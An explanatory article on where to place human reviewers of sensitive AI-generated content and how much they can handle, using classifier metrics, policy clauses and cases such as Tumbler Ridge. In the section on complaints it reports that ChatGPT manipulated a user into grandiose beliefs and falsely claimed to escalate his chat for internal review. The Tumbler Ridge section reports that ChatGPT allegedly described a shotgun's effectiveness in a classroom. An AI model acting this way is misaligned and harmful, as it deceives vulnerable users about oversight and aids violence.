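# Human review of sensitive AI-generated content: where to place it and how much it can handle

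## What human review of generated content involves

In human review of AI-generated content, a person examines text, images, audio or video, or the conversation that produced it, and has the authority to change what happens to the content. People who can only view it are not reviewers in this sense. A reviewer may release the content, block it, take it down, limit who can see it or act against the account behind it.

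People check only a small fraction of what models produce. Organisations reserve human review for sensitive content, meaning items whose wrongful release or blocking could do serious harm, as defined by each organisation's own rules. Examples include a sexual picture of a real person, a chat in which a user talks about suicide, and a leaflet that gives the wrong dose of a medicine. Software handles nearly everything else. In most schemes it also selects the items people review, so reviewers' work depends heavily on these earlier automated checks.

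### One image, from prompt to appeal

Suppose a man uploads a photograph of a former colleague to an image service and asks for a realistic picture of her in her underwear. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes the safeguards his request would face on an image generator the company released in September 2026. A language model compares the request with the company's rules and can refuse it. A second model checks the text and the uploaded photograph before generation starts. If the generator makes a picture, the second model checks that too and can block it before the man sees it.

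The card describes no human involvement in that sequence. It mentions human reviewers only for biological misuse, where people and models monitor activity after it happens and the company can suspend accounts.

If the picture gets through and the man posts it on a social network, a different organisation becomes responsible for it. The Oversight Board's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* documents what happened to a similar item on Instagram. (The Board is the independent body that Meta, Instagram's owner, set up to rule on disputed decisions.) In September 2025 a user posted an eight-second video, reportedly AI-generated, of a woman adjusting a tight dress, with her underwear visible in a few frames. The next day an automated system that looks for harmful and potentially viral posts flagged the video but did not rank it high enough for human review. A few days later two users reported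 it and one of them then appealed, but nobody read the reports or the appeal. Meta's specialists looked at the video only after that user had gone to the Board and the Board had raised the case with Meta. They left it up, but only for adults. The Board overruled them in June 2026, about nine months after the video was posted.

A person could have made a different kind of decision at each of these stages:

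| Stage | What a person could decide |
| --- | --- |
| Prompt | Allow the request, refuse it, or ask what the picture is for |
| Model output | Release the picture, discard it, or have the model change it |
| Automated check | Confirm or overrule the result, where the check is uncertain |
| After release to the user | Warn the user, suspend or close the account, report to the authorities |
| Sharing on a platform | Leave the post up, label it, restrict it to adults, remove it |
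| Complaint | Any of the same, after asking the complainant for facts |
| Appeal | Uphold or reverse the earlier decision |

Which of these positions suits which content is a separate design question. Later review leaves fewer options, since no reviewer can recall a file that a user has already saved. An appeal also presupposes that someone made a decision, and in the Instagram case no one had. The Oversight Board's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) describes an earlier case with the same problem. Meta's system automatically closed a report about a nude AI image of an Indian public figure because no reviewer had reached it within 48 hours, and then automatically closed the appeal as well.

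### What the reviewer can see

The company that runs the model has the most evidence of how an item was made. Its reviewers can, in principle, read the prompt, the uploaded files, the output, the failed attempts before it and the account's history, but they rarely browse this material freely. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) states that the company's experts examine possible abuse only when a classifier has flagged it, and that only trained staff on the responsible teams have access. *Our Approach to Child Safety*, from the AI video company Runway, describes a similar arrangement in which people review everything that the company's child-safety checks flag. In 2025 they sent 516 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for such material. Reviewers at these companies cannot easily see what a user did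 with a picture after saving it.

When an organisation publishes AI drafts under its own name, its reviewer can compare each draft with the material behind it, such as interview notes or a product photograph, and the organisation can wait for the reviewer's approval before publishing. *Pinterest Canvas* (2026) describes one example, a system that generates new backgrounds for product pictures. Trained raters use a structured template to check for small visual flaws and unsafe content, and one rater's objection is enough to mark an image as defective.

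Reviewers at a platform that only hosts the item usually have the least information. They see the post, its caption, the account and any complaints. In the Instagram case, this lack of information mattered as much as the delay. Meta told the Oversight Board that its specialists had no indication that the woman was a real person, and that the video would have been a violation if she had reported it. The poster had not disclosed using AI, and Meta did not yet detect provenance metadata in videos at scale. But the user who appealed was a friend of the woman, who had already closed her account.

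Accounts differ on whether that fact ever reached Meta through its reporting system. The Integrity Institute's *Response to Meta's Non-Consensual AI Sexualized Impersonation Under Oversight Board Review* says several users reported the video as AI impersonation. The Board, which had questioned Meta, records two reports for pornography. If the Board is right, the decisive fact was missing from the review queue, and a faster reviewer with the same information would probably have reached the same decision as Meta's specialists. The Board asked for a separate reporting category for sexualised AI impersonation and a way for trusted friends to report on a victim's behalf. Meta's published response, *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* (2026), says the company was still assessing both in September. Meta objects, with reason, that it cannot verify at scale whether friends speak for the person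 in the picture, and that false claims could lead it to remove images that adults had shared willingly.

Access also depends on who employs the reviewer. *Setting Up Content Moderation Teams*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association, notes that an outside contractor may be able to judge a message a user has reported but not to search a suspected offender's inbox.

### How generated content differs from ordinary uploads

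Platforms built their review schemes for content that people had photographed, filmed or typed, which took some effort to make. A generator removes most of that effort, and one prompt can return several images. OpenAI says its image models produce more than 3 billion pictures a week, or roughly 300,000 a minute, according to *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.5 with faster generation and precise editing* (2026). Most are harmless, but harmful ones can be just as easy to make. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) estimated from a sample that Grok, Elon Musk's AI tool, made 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. That is about 190 a minute, while a person who spent ten seconds on each image could review six a minute.

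A publisher can benefit from the same imbalance. Human review is the largest cost in the *Pinterest Canvas* pipeline, ahead of computing, so the system generates several candidate images for each product and selects the best. This yields more usable images without adding to the raters' workload.

Another difference is that reviewers may have to decide essentially the same case repeatedly. When reviewers have ruled against an image, a platform can store a digital fingerprint of it, called a hash, and remove further copies automatically. This worked in the other half of the Oversight Board's 2024 case, where Meta's experts had already ruled against an explicit AI image of an American public figure and the system removed an identical copy that another user posted. But a user who runs the same prompt again gets a new picture, with a new pose or background, and the stored fingerprint may not match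 it. Reviewers then have to judge the new picture as a separate case.

Finally, user reports are a main source of cases on social networks, but much generated content, such as a picture made in a private chat and kept on a laptop, has no other viewers to report it. Where reviewers look only at what a classifier has flagged, as OpenAI's do in child-safety cases, anything the classifier misses in private use is likely to stay unseen.

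### How platforms came to mix models and people

In Facebook's early years, people judged content but never reviewed everything on the site. Users reported posts they found inappropriate, and staff read the reports, according to *How We Review Content* (King and Gotimer, 2020), an account from inside the company. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (2026), by the digital-rights group EFF, lists spam filters, keyword blacklists and fingerprints of known abuse and terrorist material among the early automated tools. In 2017, Facebook described its use of AI against violent extremist content as fairly recent. A year later, Mark Zuckerberg told US senators that, of the ISIS and Al Qaida material the company removed, AI flagged 99% before any person saw it.

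The 2020 pandemic reduced the number of human reviewers just as social media use rose, and platforms relied more on their models. EFF argued at the time that this change should be temporary, but it lasted. By August of that year, King and Gotimer were describing what became the standard division of labour, in which models remove posts that almost certainly break a rule and people review less certain cases, ranked by severity, likely spread and likelihood of violation. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021), a paper on how Facebook simulates its review queues, gives bullying as a typical case for human review, because a reader often needs context to know whether someone is a target. Language models have since taken over part of this work too, at Meta and other companies.

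### The basic measures, with 1,000 items

A classifier here is a model that estimates whether an item breaks a rule. The moderation model described in OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) is typical. For each text or image, it returns an overall flag, plus a yes or no and a score for each category, such as violence or self-harm. The classifier score runs from 0 to 1, and a higher score means that a violation is more likely. The score threshold is the score at which a system releases an item, blocks it or sends it to a human reviewer.

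Suppose 20 of 1,000 generated images break a rule. The base rate, the share of all items that break the rule, is 2%. The operator has a person review every image that scores 0.7 or more, and 50 images do.

| | Breaks the rule | Acceptable | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 16 | 34 | 50 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 946 | 950 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged items that break the rule, here 16 of 50, or 32%. Recall is the share of rule-breaking items that the classifier flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable items that it wrongly flags, here 34 of 980, or about 3.5%. Even at that rate, two-thirds of the reviewers' cases are acceptable images, because acceptable images outnumber the others 49 to 1. If violations were ten times rarer and the classifier had the same recall and false positive rate, precision would fall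 to about 4%. In practice, nobody would know about the 4 missed images unless someone also checked items that the classifier passed.

Published figures need the same care. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports a test in which the generator made 3,112 images from prompts that testers had written to provoke violations. An automated grader judged that 685 of the images broke the rules. The check on images caught 598 of those, a recall of 87.3%, and the check on prompts raised the total to 658, or 96.1%. Because the prompts were written to provoke violations, the 22% share of violating images doesn't show the base rate in ordinary use. Recall was also measured against another model's judgement rather than a person's.

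A classifier's average detection rate can also hide a lower rate for some groups. In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier for child sexual abuse images with a model card, a document that describes how a model performs and where it fails. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, point out that the classifier's main signal caught 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups in the card. Reviewers who receive only flagged images would see fewer of the cases involving Black children, and could not tell from the queue that any were missing.

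Precision matters most to the people who review the flags. OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones, which would make each flag roughly twice as likely to be right. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that reviewers at fal, an early partner, confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. They did not confirm the other 28%, so even high-confidence flags need a human decision. Organisations that want free access to the classifier must have a way to review flagged content and report it to NCMEC, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026).

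Turnaround time is the time from when an item enters the queue to when it is decided. If the 50 flagged images all arrive at once and a single reviewer spends three minutes on each, the first has a turnaround time of three minutes and the last two and a half hours. Laws increasingly set a limit. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 gives platforms 48 hours from notification to remove non-consensual intimate imagery, and India allows 24 hours after a complaint. An average turnaround time can make a scheme look better than it is if it covers only the cases that reviewers decided, because it leaves out reports that the system closed unread.

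### Decisions and labels

Each review can produce a decision, which changes what happens to the item, and a label, which records whether the item broke a given rule. Organisations use labels to train and test classifiers. King and Gotimer say that Facebook's models need large amounts of data from reviewers' past work. Makhijani and colleagues describe dividing reviewers' hours between enforcement and labelling as a separate planning problem.

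Decisions and training labels have different requirements. A decision on a harmful post becomes less useful with every hour that the post gathers views. A training label can often wait a week, but it has to agree with the labels that other reviewers give to similar items. Context that helps a reviewer make a decision can also make the label misleading. A reviewer may rightly remove one picture because the woman in it has complained and leave up another that looks just like it, but a classifier that processes only the pixels then learns from two contradictory examples. Errors in labels can also spread further. When Meta's specialists wrongly cleared the Instagram video, their decision affected only one post, and the Board could reverse it. If the same judgement had gone into a training set, it would have taught a classifier to pass similar videos, and reversing the decision on the post would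 not have removed the label.

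## Deciding which content needs a person

An organisation has to decide in advance which items to block, which to hold for a person and which to release. Two reviewers who have only the word "sensitive" to guide them will soon disagree. One might hold every picture of a gun, while the other releases anything short of an open threat.

Five features of an item help determine whether it needs human review. Severity is how much harm a wrong decision does, reversibility is how far that harm can be undone, and reach is how many people it affects. Context dependence is how much a reviewer must know beyond the item itself, such as who is in a picture or what a patient is allergic to. The fifth feature is whether the harm falls on the user, who chose to ask, or on someone who had no say. OpenAI made this last distinction in an August 2025 policy quoted by Mother Jones (2026). Although a death would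 be equally severe in either case, the company said it might report threats against other people to the police but was not referring self-harm cases, to respect users' privacy.

The grades also apply to wrongful blocking, because a filter that blocks a warning about a drug interaction can hurt a patient as badly as one that lets a wrong dose through.

### Four items, graded

The grades below are illustrations, and a hospital or an election authority would probably argue with some of them.

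| | Sexual image of a real person | AI-drafted medical reply | Political deepfake | Chat that hints at violence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severity | High | Trivial to fatal, depending on the advice | Medium to high | Extreme, in very few cases |
| Reversibility | Poor once someone saves it | Good until the patient acts | Poor close to a vote | None after an attack |
| Reach | One viewer to millions | One patient | Up to a whole electorate | A few people to dozens |
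| Dependence on context | Low if the rules ban all such images, high if consent matters | High | High | Very high |
| Who bears the harm | The person shown | The patient | Voters and the person imitated | Possible victims, or a user under false suspicion |
| Treatment | Block automatically, with an appeal to a person | Hold for a clinician | Block clear fakes, send claimed satire to a person | Flag automatically, let a person decide |

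Adding up a score for each feature would be misleading, because the sexual image and the violent chat would both come out near the top but need different treatment. Four of the features indicate how serious an error would be. Dependence on context indicates whether a person is likely to decide better than software, so it belongs in a separate step.

The sexual image is grave, and the only open question is whether the person in it consented. A reviewer at an image service can rarely tell from a prompt, but the service can avoid the question by banning a wider class of content. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans non-consensual intimate imagery, including AI-generated material, and separately bans all sexually explicit content, so nobody needs to establish consent for explicit images. The wider ban also denies adults harmless erotica. A social network that permits some sexual content can't avoid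 the question this way, and its reviewers need facts from outside the picture, as the Instagram case showed.

A clinic that uses a model to draft answers to patients' messages needs to sort those answers by type before it can write a rule for reviewing them. A workable rule might be: "Hold any reply that names a diagnosis, a drug or a dose for a particular patient. Approve it only after checking it against the patient's record. If the record is missing, do not approve it." Replies about opening hours can go out without review. The last sentence of the rule matters most, because without it reviewers who lack information will each improvise differently. The clinic also needs a fast route for urgent messages, because holding a reply to someone with chest pain is dangerous.

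Reviewers of a political deepfake, meaning a realistic synthetic picture, video or recording of a political figure, have to judge how an audience will take it. Anthropic bans undisclosed synthetic media that falsely appears to come from a real candidate, but its ban on impersonation allows clearly disclosed parody and satire. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid using a person's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". Software can look for a label or match a face, but judging whether a joke caption would fool anybody is harder. Wrongly allowing or blocking such content does more harm in the last days before a vote.

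Context matters more for judging chats that hint at violence than for any other content in the table. People write about killing when they are angry, frightened, working on a novel or following the news. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that a single message may look harmless even when the pattern over a long conversation does not. The company gives this as a reason for having trained staff read flagged conversations in context, since its automated systems can detect a signal without identifying the intent behind it.

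### When an automatic block is better

Severe harm alone is a poor reason to have a person review content. No caption or motive makes child sexual abuse material acceptable, so a reviewer deciding whether to release it would have nothing to weigh. Review would only add delay and expose another person to the image. The volume of cases is another reason not to require it. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC for the first half of 2026, about 700 a day.

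Reporting a user requires more certainty than blocking an image, because a wrong report could start a criminal investigation into an innocent person, while a wrong block denies them one picture. fal's reviewers did not confirm 28% of flags, a rate that would be tolerable for blocking but much too high for reporting. The same item can therefore need an automatic block and a human decision about whether to report it.

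Milder content, such as bullying, can need human review more than severe content does. "See you at school tomorrow" may be a friendly message or the tenth in a bullying campaign. One wrong decision does less harm than it would with severe content, so an organisation might accept slower review, but it gains little by relying on a filter that checks each message separately.

Sometimes a company makes an ambiguous category clear by ignoring context. OpenAI did this in a post of 30 October 2026, which Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) summarises. ChatGPT will restrict reconstructions of past mass attacks, including details of the weapons and how the attackers got them. The restriction applies whatever the user's age or reason for asking, so a historian will get the same limited answer as a would-be imitator. Teenagers will also get less practical information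 about weapons, even when nothing suggests that they mean harm.

The same announcement included a milder automatic step. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone appears to be fixating on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause the account after several such chats, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). Software will make mistakes here too, but a user can recover from an ended chat far more easily than from a police visit, so it is reasonable to act on weaker evidence.

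### Uses that developers allow only with human review

AI developers also tell their customers when a person must check a model's work. Anthropic's current policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to the policy tracker ConductAtlas. It applies to recommendations in 11 areas:

- legal advice, medical advice, and personal investment or tax advice
- decisions on credit, insurance, housing and employment
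- education and professional credentials, including admissions and some exam grading
- access to healthcare, and public benefits and services
- legal status and adjudication, including asylum and immigration

In these areas, Anthropic requires a qualified person to "meaningfully review" the recommendation, with authority to change it, before anyone delivers it as advice or acts on it. The reviewer must have the training or experience to evaluate the output in that field, plus a licence where the law requires one, and remains responsible for the result. Customers must also tell the affected individual that AI was involved.

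The exclusions are as useful to a rule-writer as the list. Explaining how a treatment works needs no reviewer, but recommending it to a particular patient does. Carrying out a decision a person has already made is exempt, and so is applying a fixed formula when the model exercises no judgement about the individual. Anthropic also doesn't require review before certain decisions that wholly favour the individual, such as granting a public benefit or paying an insurance claim, though a partial payment does not qualify. This exemption depends on who a mistake would harm, since a mistaken payment costs the insurer money but a mistaken refusal can leave a sick person without care.

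OpenAI's policies, effective 20 November 2026, bar customers from building or offering tools that give others tailored advice requiring a licence "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". They also bar automating high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review. The sensitive areas they list overlap heavily with Anthropic's list, and add critical infrastructure, product safety components, and national security, intelligence and law enforcement. Anthropic, by contrast, prohibits using its models to make or suggest decisions in criminal justice, so adding a reviewer would not make such a use acceptable.

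Both companies have recently changed what these duties cover. In August 2025 Anthropic required review only for consumer-facing outputs, not for dealings between businesses. Its 2026 text covers anyone who uses its products to make a high-risk recommendation about an individual. OpenAI's *Usage policies* of October 2025 covered high-stakes "decisions". The new clause covers "actions", which OpenAI defines to include transactions and submissions, so it suits models that now file forms and move money as well as give opinions.

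These clauses require the customer to do the review. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes such terms as a way for developers to shift liability to users. That doesn't make the requirement a bad one, but neither company sets a minimum time per case or a test of whether a review was meaningful, so a clinic that copies "meaningfully review" into its handbook still hasn't told its staff what counts as a meaningful review.

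### Tumbler Ridge: a person looked

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account whose owner had described scenarios involving gun violence, and the account went to human review. Reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's usage policies and whether the account warranted a referral to the police, according to a letter to the Canadian government from Ann O'Leary, the company's vice president of global policy (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI banned the account for a breach but did not refer it to the police, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold. Mother Jones reports that a group of staff debated whether to notify the police and that company leaders decided the case did not meet the threshold.

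On 10 February 2026, the account's owner, an 18-year-old, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five children and a teacher at the secondary school before killing herself. About 25 other people were injured, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). After the ban, she had used a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but the company discovered this account only after her name became public. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reported.

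Nobody had read the reports in the Instagram case, but here the software flagged the right account, people examined it and the company acted within the month. Going by OpenAI's account, the weak point was the criterion. The word "planning" led reviewers to look for a target, a means and a date, but someone preparing an attack need not type all of those into a chatbot. The word "imminent" was also a problem because the attack came eight months later, so even a reviewer who had foreseen it exactly could have concluded that it was not imminent.

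OpenAI's published wording has changed since then:

| When | Wording of the criterion |
| --- | --- |
| June 2025, as O'Leary described it | "credible and imminent planning" |
| August 2025 | "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", which OpenAI "may" refer |
| February 2026 | "potential risk of imminent violence", even if the user does not discuss target, means and timing |
| April 2026 | "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", in which case "we notify law enforcement" |

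The change from "planning" to "risk" matters most because reviewers no longer need to find the parts of a plan in the conversation. Mental health and behavioural experts also help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun revising the criteria several months before her letter, and that under the new protocol it would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered the account today. Every revision has kept the word "imminent", but OpenAI has not published how soon an attack must seem before a reviewer may call it imminent, so a new reviewer could still read the word narrowly.

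OpenAI's statement about the June 2025 account is hard to test because the people who made it already knew about the attack, and outsiders have not had the full record. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the company withheld the conversations from the provincial government, which sued it in California in September. Days later, British Columbia's attorney general said she was shocked by an article on some of the alleged exchanges. In them, ChatGPT vividly described the effectiveness of a shotgun in a classroom, according to *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (The Canadian Press, 2026). A fairer test of the new criterion would mix the original file with other flagged accounts and give them to reviewers who don't know which user went on to kill.

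A rival explanation is that the reviewers judged correctly and someone overruled them. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes 30 complaints filed in September by people present at the shooting. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigations team found a credible threat against real people and recommended telling the Canadian police, but that the company's global affairs team, which handles public relations, rejected the recommendation. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called the claim that the head of that team was involved "absolutely false" and denied that public relations played any part. If the plaintiffs are right, better wording would not have been enough, and OpenAI would also have had to decide who could overrule its investigators and on what grounds.

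Nobody knows whether a referral would have prevented the attack. Police had been to the home in 2023 after a fire, and had at one point confiscated guns there and later returned them, though the shooter used different guns in the attack. The shooter had also been hospitalised involuntarily. OpenAI's reviewers presumably knew none of this, and the police did not have the chats. Threat-assessment teams, which bring together mental health and police expertise, exist to combine such information. A company that waits for a conversation alone to prove the danger is setting too high a standard, because a conversation usually can't prove it.

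### The risk to innocent users

A looser criterion will also lead to more police reports about harmless people. Michael German, a former FBI agent and civil liberties advocate, told Mother Jones that this kind of monitoring produces "lots of false alarms" and that police have often mishandled the reports they receive. When OpenAI explained its original decision, it cited the distress that unnecessary police involvement can cause individuals and families.

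ChatGPT has more than 800 million users, according to Mother Jones. Suppose that one in a million is preparing an attack, and that OpenAI refers 80% of those people and only one in 100,000 of everyone else. It would refer about 640 dangerous users and 8,000 harmless ones. More than nine in ten referrals would be wrong, even with such a low error rate for harmless users.

OpenAI's actual referrals are far fewer than that. It made over 200 in the third quarter of 2026, or roughly one for every four million users. But a small total does not show that the referrals were right. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter, no breakdown by country and no count of arrests or charges. So we cannot tell from the total whether the looser criterion raised the number of referrals, or how many concerned people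 who posed no danger. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not said which figures it will contain.

Two earlier cases illustrate what a referral can lead to. In Florida, a 25-year-old man told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend before the end of the month. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and the local police who received the chats found that he had also been harassing her by phone and text. He pleaded guilty to three felony charges in August and received eight years' probation, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of a USA Today report. The referral looks well founded, but it is weak evidence for the looser criterion because he had named a victim and a deadline and might well have met the old criterion.

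The other case is much less clear. Brazilian authorities held a 36-year-old farmer for 54 days on an accusation that, over two months, he had talked to ChatGPT about killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI had given the information to the FBI, which passed it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. He left custody in August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and says that OpenAI handed over only what the man typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The Florida police file also lacked the replies. OpenAI's reviewers judge a conversation in context, and the police need that context at least as much, because a request to continue a violent scene reads differently when ChatGPT's previous reply is a chapter of a novel.

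## Choosing where the reviewer sits

An organisation can place human reviewers at six points: before a user gets access, before an output is released, after a flag, after a complaint, on appeal, and before a consequence such as a ban or an alert. OpenAI's staff read the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chats only after software had flagged them, when ChatGPT had already answered. Large schemes usually combine several points.

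### Six positions for a reviewer

Vetting users before they get access can keep a dangerous tool away from people who have no good reason to use it. Each user waits once, perhaps for a few days, and then works without delay. OpenAI gives only selected partner companies free access to the child-abuse image classifier it released in November, according to Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026). Vetting makes sense here because an abuser with open access could alter an image until the classifier passed it. But the reviewer knows only who the applicant is and what they say they want, not what they will ask for six months later. Vetting also fails when an approved user shares a login or a banned user returns under another name.

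Holding an output until a person approves it can stop a bad item before anyone acts on it, but it also delays every good item for as long as the queue takes. The reviewer has the draft and often the material behind it, but can't know how readers will respond. Holds tend to fail when reviewing becomes routine, since someone who has approved 200 sound drafts in a row may only skim the next one.

Reviewing output after the software flags it doesn't delay the user, who already has it. The review comes too late to prevent the first harm, but it can prevent later ones, such as more pictures from the same account. The reviewer can also read what came before and after the flagged item, which often settles cases involving chats. This approach fails when the software misses an item or flags more than the staff can review. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late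 To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing content in millions of ChatGPT messages.

A complaint can supply facts that no software has, such as that the woman in a video never agreed to it. Review can then limit further spread, but it starts only after someone has noticed the harm and found the right form, which can take weeks. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, analysed more than a million words of chats in which ChatGPT persuaded Allan Brooks, over nearly a month, that the fate of the world depended on him. When Brooks recovered and asked ChatGPT to report this to OpenAI, it falsely told him that it was escalating the conversation for internal review. Adler also found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages in these chats. Reviewers working from such flags could have reached Brooks well before he complained.

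Appeals can undo a wrongful block or ban, although the user goes without the picture or the account in the meantime. The appeal reviewer can have more information than any other reviewer, with the item, the original decision and the user's explanation. Appeals do less to correct wrongful releases, because the people harmed often don't know that anyone made a decision. They also fail when the second reviewer has the same evidence as the first and just as little time.

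Finally, software can handle the content while a person approves any consequence for the user. This can stop a false alarm from getting someone's account closed or bringing the police to their door. Only the consequence is delayed, and because such cases are rare, the reviewer can spend half an hour on each and read the account's history. However, the response to a real emergency has to wait as well. Small consequences don't need a person's approval. Technopolis News reports that when a user asks ChatGPT for material that sexualises children, it now displays a warning and suspends the account for 24 hours, and repeat offenders risk losing the account permanently. A mistaken suspension ends the next day, but a mistaken permanent removal can destroy years of saved work, so a person should approve the removal.

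### What each position costs in hours

Suppose a service produces 1,000,000 items a day, a review takes one minute, and 1,000 of the items (0.1%) break a rule. The classifier flags 1% of all items, including 80% of those that break a rule, and users report 0.05% of all items.

| What people review | Items a day | Hours a day | Rule-breaking items they could find |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything | 1,000,000 | 16,667 | 1,000 |
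| Flagged items | 10,000 | 167 | 800 |
| Reported items | 500 | 8.3 | 500 at most, if every report is right |

Reviewing everything would take 100 times as much work as reviewing flagged content and find only 200 more violations. One person could review the reports in a long working day, but would probably find far fewer than 500 violations, because people also report things they merely dislike.

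The base rate can change this comparison. If 2% of the items broke the rule, there would be 20,000 violations a day, and 10,000 flags could cover at most half of them. The service would then need software to block many items without review.

The one-minute assumption suits a single picture, but reading all of Brooks's chats at 250 words a minute would take about 67 hours. Appeals and decisions about consequences come up less often but take longer to review. If appeals come from 40 of the 800 people whose items reviewers block, and each takes ten minutes, they add 6.7 hours of work a day. Ten possible police referrals at half an hour each add another five hours. The time needed for vetting depends on the number of new users, not on how much each of them later generates.

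*Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (Son, Baek and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two ways a model can reduce these loads. When people review reported content, the model can remove the clearly harmful items and leave them the rest. When people screen all new content, the model can pass the clearly harmless items. The model's mistakes in the first case affect people whose harmless posts are removed, while its mistakes in the second affect users who see harmful posts.

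### When to hold and when to release

Suppose a reviewer will look at an item either way, and the organisation only has to decide whether the item waits. Let *p* be the chance that the item is harmful and *q* the chance that the reviewer notices if it is. Let *L* be the lasting harm, meaning the part that a later removal could not undo, and let *W* be the cost of making an acceptable item wait. On average, holding the item prevents harm of *p* × *q* × *L* and costs (1 − *p*) × *W*. Holding is therefore worthwhile when

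*p* × *q* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *W*

Holding an item gains almost nothing if taking it down an hour later would undo all the harm, because *L* is then close to zero. If nobody minds the wait, *W* is close to zero and even a small risk justifies a hold. It therefore makes sense to hold an item when the harm would be irreversible and the user can wait, and otherwise to release it and review it afterwards.

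How much worse the lasting harm must be than the delay to justify holding items for review depends heavily on *p*. If one draft in 100 is harmful and the reviewer catches half of the harmful ones, the harm must be about 200 times as bad as the delay. A wrong dose of a medicine easily meets that test, but a wrong closing time for the car park doesn't. If only one item in 100,000 is harmful, the ratio rises to about 200,000, so few services could justify holding everything. But if a classifier picks out items of which 32% are harmful, the ratio for those items falls to about four, so holding only them can be sensible even where holding everything isn't.

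The rule works least well when the harm is irreversible and the user can't wait. The organisation then has to split the task, with software giving a safe but limited response at once and a person deciding whatever can wait. The formula also leaves out automatic blocking, which may be better than either holding content for review or releasing it.

### The rule in four settings

A newsroom can usually hold AI drafts until an editor has reviewed them, since most articles can wait half an hour. Reviewing before publication matters because a correction never reaches everyone who read a false accusation. Breaking news is harder to hold, but a newsroom can publish two sentences that an editor has checked while the longer AI draft waits for review.

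Clinical replies also suit a hold, and a clinic can split the task when a message is urgent. If a patient reports chest pain, software can immediately send a message that clinicians approved in advance, telling the patient to call an ambulance, while the drafted reply waits for a clinician. The hold stops only the errors that the clinician notices, and doctors miss many errors in AI drafts, which lowers *q*.

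Consumer image generators should automatically block pictures flagged as sexual images of real people, because a reviewer could rarely establish consent. Under the formula, these pictures would be held for review instead, since the harm is irreversible once the user has saved the picture and the user could probably wait an hour for it. Reviewers are more useful after the flag, when they can look for repeated attempts by the same account and decide on bans and reports. A retailer that generates its own product pictures can hold them for review, because no customer is waiting for each one.

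Holding replies for human review would break a live chat, because the user expects an answer within seconds. For someone in distress, an hour of silence could itself do harm. The service has to release the replies and rely on software to make them safer. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI plans to have ChatGPT answer more conservatively when a user's recent chats contain warning signs of violence. People can then review flagged conversations and approve any serious consequence.

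### OpenAI's review chain

OpenAI's process for possible violence in ChatGPT follows this pattern. The OpenAI statement on community safety from April 2026 describes these steps:

1. Software scans what users write and how they behave. It includes classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and tools that match known files by their hashes.
2. Trained staff assess each flagged account or conversation, including the surrounding messages and any pattern over time. They work in secure systems with limited access to user information.
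3. These reviewers can dismiss the case or lower its priority, find that the user broke the rules or may carry out violence, or pass it on for more detailed human review.
4. If OpenAI finds an offence that warrants a ban, it aims to revoke access immediately. It may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop new ones. The user can appeal.
5. Cases with signs of serious real-world harm go to a deeper investigation, which assesses the risk against structured criteria. If the case meets its criterion for a referral, OpenAI notifies the police.

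This arrangement uses expert time sensibly. The first reader of a chat doesn't have to decide whether to call the police, and the investigators who make that decision can concentrate on a small number of cases.

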